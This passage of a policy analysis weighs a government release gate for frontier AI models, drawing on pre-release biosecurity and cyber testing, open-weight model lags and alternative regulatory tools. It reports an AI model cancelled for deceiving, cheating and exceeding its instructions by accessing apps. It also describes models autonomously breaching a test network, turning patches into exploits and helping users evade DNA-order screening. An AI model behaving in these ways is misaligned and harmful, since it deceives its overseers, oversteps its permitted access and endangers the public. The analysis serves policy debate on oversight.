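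If an official refused a release, the developer could still keep the model on its own servers and use it to train a more powerful one. A release gate might even encourage this, because a company that can't sell its best model has more computing power free for research.

Congress could extend the gate to internal use, but a model that staff start using while it is still in training has no obvious launch date. A limit on the activity itself might work better. Hashim and colleagues mention a proposal to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to research and development. Inspectors would have to check how the company used its computers, which is a different job from testing a finished model.

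### Open-weight and foreign models

An American gate would apply to Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, but not to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had published a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared both with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. As of December 3, 93 days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached Kimi's score, and 177 days since one first reached Ergo's.

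If officials had refused to approve Ergo, they would have held back a weaker model than Kimi, which anyone could download. The refusal could still make sense if Ergo were better than Kimi at something dangerous. Overall scores don't show whether it was, particularly since Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's hacking ability.

Kimi's weights came out 64 days after the matching American model, and that gap is a better figure for judging a 30-day hold. If the government had held the American model for 30 days, its lead would have shrunk to 34 days. With a 90-day hold, the length in the May draft of Executive Order 14409, Kimi's weights would have been public 26 days before the American model. This assumes that Moonshot would have kept to the same schedule. If Moonshot trained Kimi on the American model's answers, a hold would have delayed Kimi too.

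Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public questions. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By any of these estimates, a 30-day hold would end before open models caught up, but repeated extensions would soon outlast the lag.

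Even a short head start can help defenders if they use it to fix software. Software makers would also have to deliver the fixes to users quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October finding that the GLM 5.3 model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

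Congress could partly restrict foreign models. It could require a license to sell Americans online access to Kimi, or forbid American companies from hosting its weights. Neither rule would remove copies people already had, and a foreign criminal would have no reason to obey either one.

### What counts as a new model

A law that required review of every new model but exempted updates might not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if Moonshot were an American company. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Yet according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the new version scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even after Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

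Reviewing every update would instead create a heavy workload for the reviewer. OpenAI made five releases in about 11 weeks: GPT-6 Astra in early September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, an update to those two on October 7, GPT-6.1 Sol by late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17. Four companies working at that pace would send the reviewer about 20 submissions in the same period. If each had a 30-day hold, many of the holds would overlap.

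The October update came with its own safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers subjects such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether the models obey restrictions. A law could build on this practice by requiring the developer to notify the agency of every update and run a short set of agreed tests. A full review would follow only if the model's dangerous abilities rose by more than a stated margin or the developer weakened its safeguards. The agency would have to repeat some of the tests itself, because a developer could otherwise avoid review by testing badly.

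The rule would have to cover safeguards too, or a company could remove its filters a week after approval.

### What testers can learn in time

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its public launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio received access. |
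| October 30 | It sent OpenAI its first findings. |
| November 6 | It received updated versions of the model. |
| November 13 | It delivered its final report. |
| November 17 | OpenAI released the model. |

SecureBio tested whether the model would help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models tested this way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix repaired a second layer of protection that would matter if someone got past the filters.

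A reviewer with legal power could have required that repair before release. The company made the repair voluntarily, and the whole exercise took no more than 30 days.

AISI's tests of the same model for hacking were more alarming. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many good security practices and, unlike earlier test networks, had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

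Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of how the model performs against that network. If its true success rate per run were below about 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5%. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the model usually defeats a network like Zero Energy under the same conditions.

Those conditions favored the model. It ran without its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The test shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, so a reviewer would need a separate test of how easily an attacker could get around them.

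The result would be a better reason to impose conditions than to refuse the release outright. An official could require strong filters, identity checks for customers who wanted weaker ones, and a period in which only defenders had access. For an open-weight release, the same result would be a good reason to refuse, since users can strip safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Refusing only GPT-6.2 Astra would also have left on sale GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten the same network. To treat the two alike, the official would have needed the power to issue a stop order for GPT-6 Astra.

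AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, but it had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now beat it every time, so the test can hardly show whether the next one is more dangerous. Thirty days is enough to run good existing tests, but a reviewer would have to start building harder ones long before it knew which model it would test with them.

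Tests also give stronger grounds for blocking a release than for approving one. A successful break-in proves that the model can carry one out, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too early.

### American and British testers

AISI, a research organisation within a British government department, has no more power to block a release than CAISI does, but its budget is about eight times as large. It also has a specialist team for cyber and autonomous systems, and its chief executive speaks publicly about its results. CAISI has only an acting head, though it can borrow experts from other federal agencies.

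The British institute could support a release gate better today, but that role would demand more of it than research does. It published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. A licensing agency would have to decide before the launch, give reasons and defend them in court, where the company's lawyers would first point to the setup error. It would also need enough staff to test several companies' models at once.

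### The case for a gate

Supporters of a release gate argue that a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch should not have the final say on whether its product is safe. A case from September complicates that argument, because OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

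OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a developer can stop itself at real cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. A different company, or OpenAI in a worse financial year, might have launched the model. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later supports his point. OpenAI had itself rated that model "Critical" for cyber capability. The model's safeguards may well justify the release, but OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree.

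The other main argument is that a known process is fairer than improvised orders like the one Anthropic received in June. With a gate, every developer would know in advance what to submit, how long to wait and where to appeal. The gate would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which is partly why Dario Amodei supports a power to block releases.

A release gate would not by itself end improvised orders, because officials could still use export controls after approving a model. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict those powers in the law that creates the gate, as the FRONTIER Act would do for emergencies.

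### The objections and the replies

President Trump objects to the delay a review would cause, and Kimi's 64-day lag is a reasonable argument against long reviews. Supporters can answer that a review can overlap with a company's final preparations, since SecureBio and AISI finished their tests before OpenAI's launch date. That would require enough testers. If submissions had to queue, a 30-day review could take 60 days, and hospitals and banks that wanted a useful model for defense would also have to wait.

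Another objection, from David Sacks, is that licensing would favor large companies. A coalition of more than 25 groups has made a related complaint about the existing voluntary review. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed the review's rules for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition wants the administration to publish the rules.

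Publication would solve the problem of secrecy, and a high spending threshold would exempt most startups. But a delay would still hurt the startups above the threshold more than it would hurt large companies. During a month-long wait, OpenAI can keep selling its older models, while a company with a single product may have to pay its staff and computing bills with nothing to sell.

The risk of political misuse is harder to answer. Hashim and colleagues, who want the government to act against catastrophic risks, call the current executive branch "capricious" and think relying on it is unwise. A gate would give officials influence over every launch, including those of companies that had criticized the president. Supporters reply that officials already have such influence, as the June order showed, and that written standards and court review would limit it. Written standards would do so, but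 a developer that wins in court after six months has still missed its launch date. The choice depends partly on whether one expects officials to abuse a formal power more or less than they abuse informal pressure.

Critics also doubt that the government has the expertise to assess models. Mingyan Liu notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that independent research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centers already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

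Liu designed this for the voluntary review, but it would suit a gate even better, because a wrong answer would then keep a product off the market. It would add some time to each review, but it would also give a court more to examine than one official's opinion.

These objections are weaker against a narrow gate, limited to a few measurable dangers and with a firm deadline, than against a general license. A narrow gate would still miss harm inside companies, so the argument for it depends on what else Congress does.

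### The main alternatives

| Tool | Harm inside the company | A risky update | A dangerous first release | Foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Misses it | Stops it only if the law covers updates | Can stop it | Misses them |
| Developer license | Can require precautions | Can require testing | Can stop it only by restricting the company | Misses them |
| Outside audit | Can find it | Can find it | Can warn about it | Misses them |
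| Incident reporting | Reveals it afterward | Reveals harm afterward | Reveals harm afterward | Misses most harm |
| Liability | May deter it | May deter it | May deter it | Hard to enforce abroad |

Incident reporting is the least burdensome of these tools, but Anthropic's disclosures show how it could fail. One of the four break-ins happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have started until then. An initial search of roughly 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as severe. A reporting law would need to require searches like this, because otherwise it would give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

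Liability would let victims recover their losses and give developers a financial reason to be careful. Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, could easily compensate the owners of 15 infected systems. The victims might have to prove that Anthropic, and not the testing partner that built the exercise, was careless. Liability works less well for a disaster whose cost exceeds the developer's assets. Congress dealt with that problem for nuclear power in 1957 by requiring reactor owners to carry insurance, and could do the same for frontier developers.

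Outside auditors can examine what happens between launches. After the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to records from other periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. A reviewer would normally get less access before a launch. But Anthropic chose the auditor and agreed to the terms, and another company could refuse. The California report that Governor Newsom commissioned proposes independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which would make access depend less on a company's goodwill.

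Licensing developers would go furthest toward covering internal use. A company would need a license to train or run frontier models, and would keep it by meeting conditions on security, testing and staff. One condition could be that test networks have no route to the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its four incidents. The license would also cover updates without a new application for each one. But suspending a license would shut down every product the company sells, so officials might hesitate to do it over one bad model. A new company also could not start work until it had qualified.

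Congress could combine the two kinds of license. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each new type of aircraft and separately certifies the manufacturer's production system, so it can act against an unsafe design without closing the factory. An AI regulator with both powers could refuse to license one model while letting the developer keep selling its others. It could also inspect the developer's test networks even when no launch was planned.
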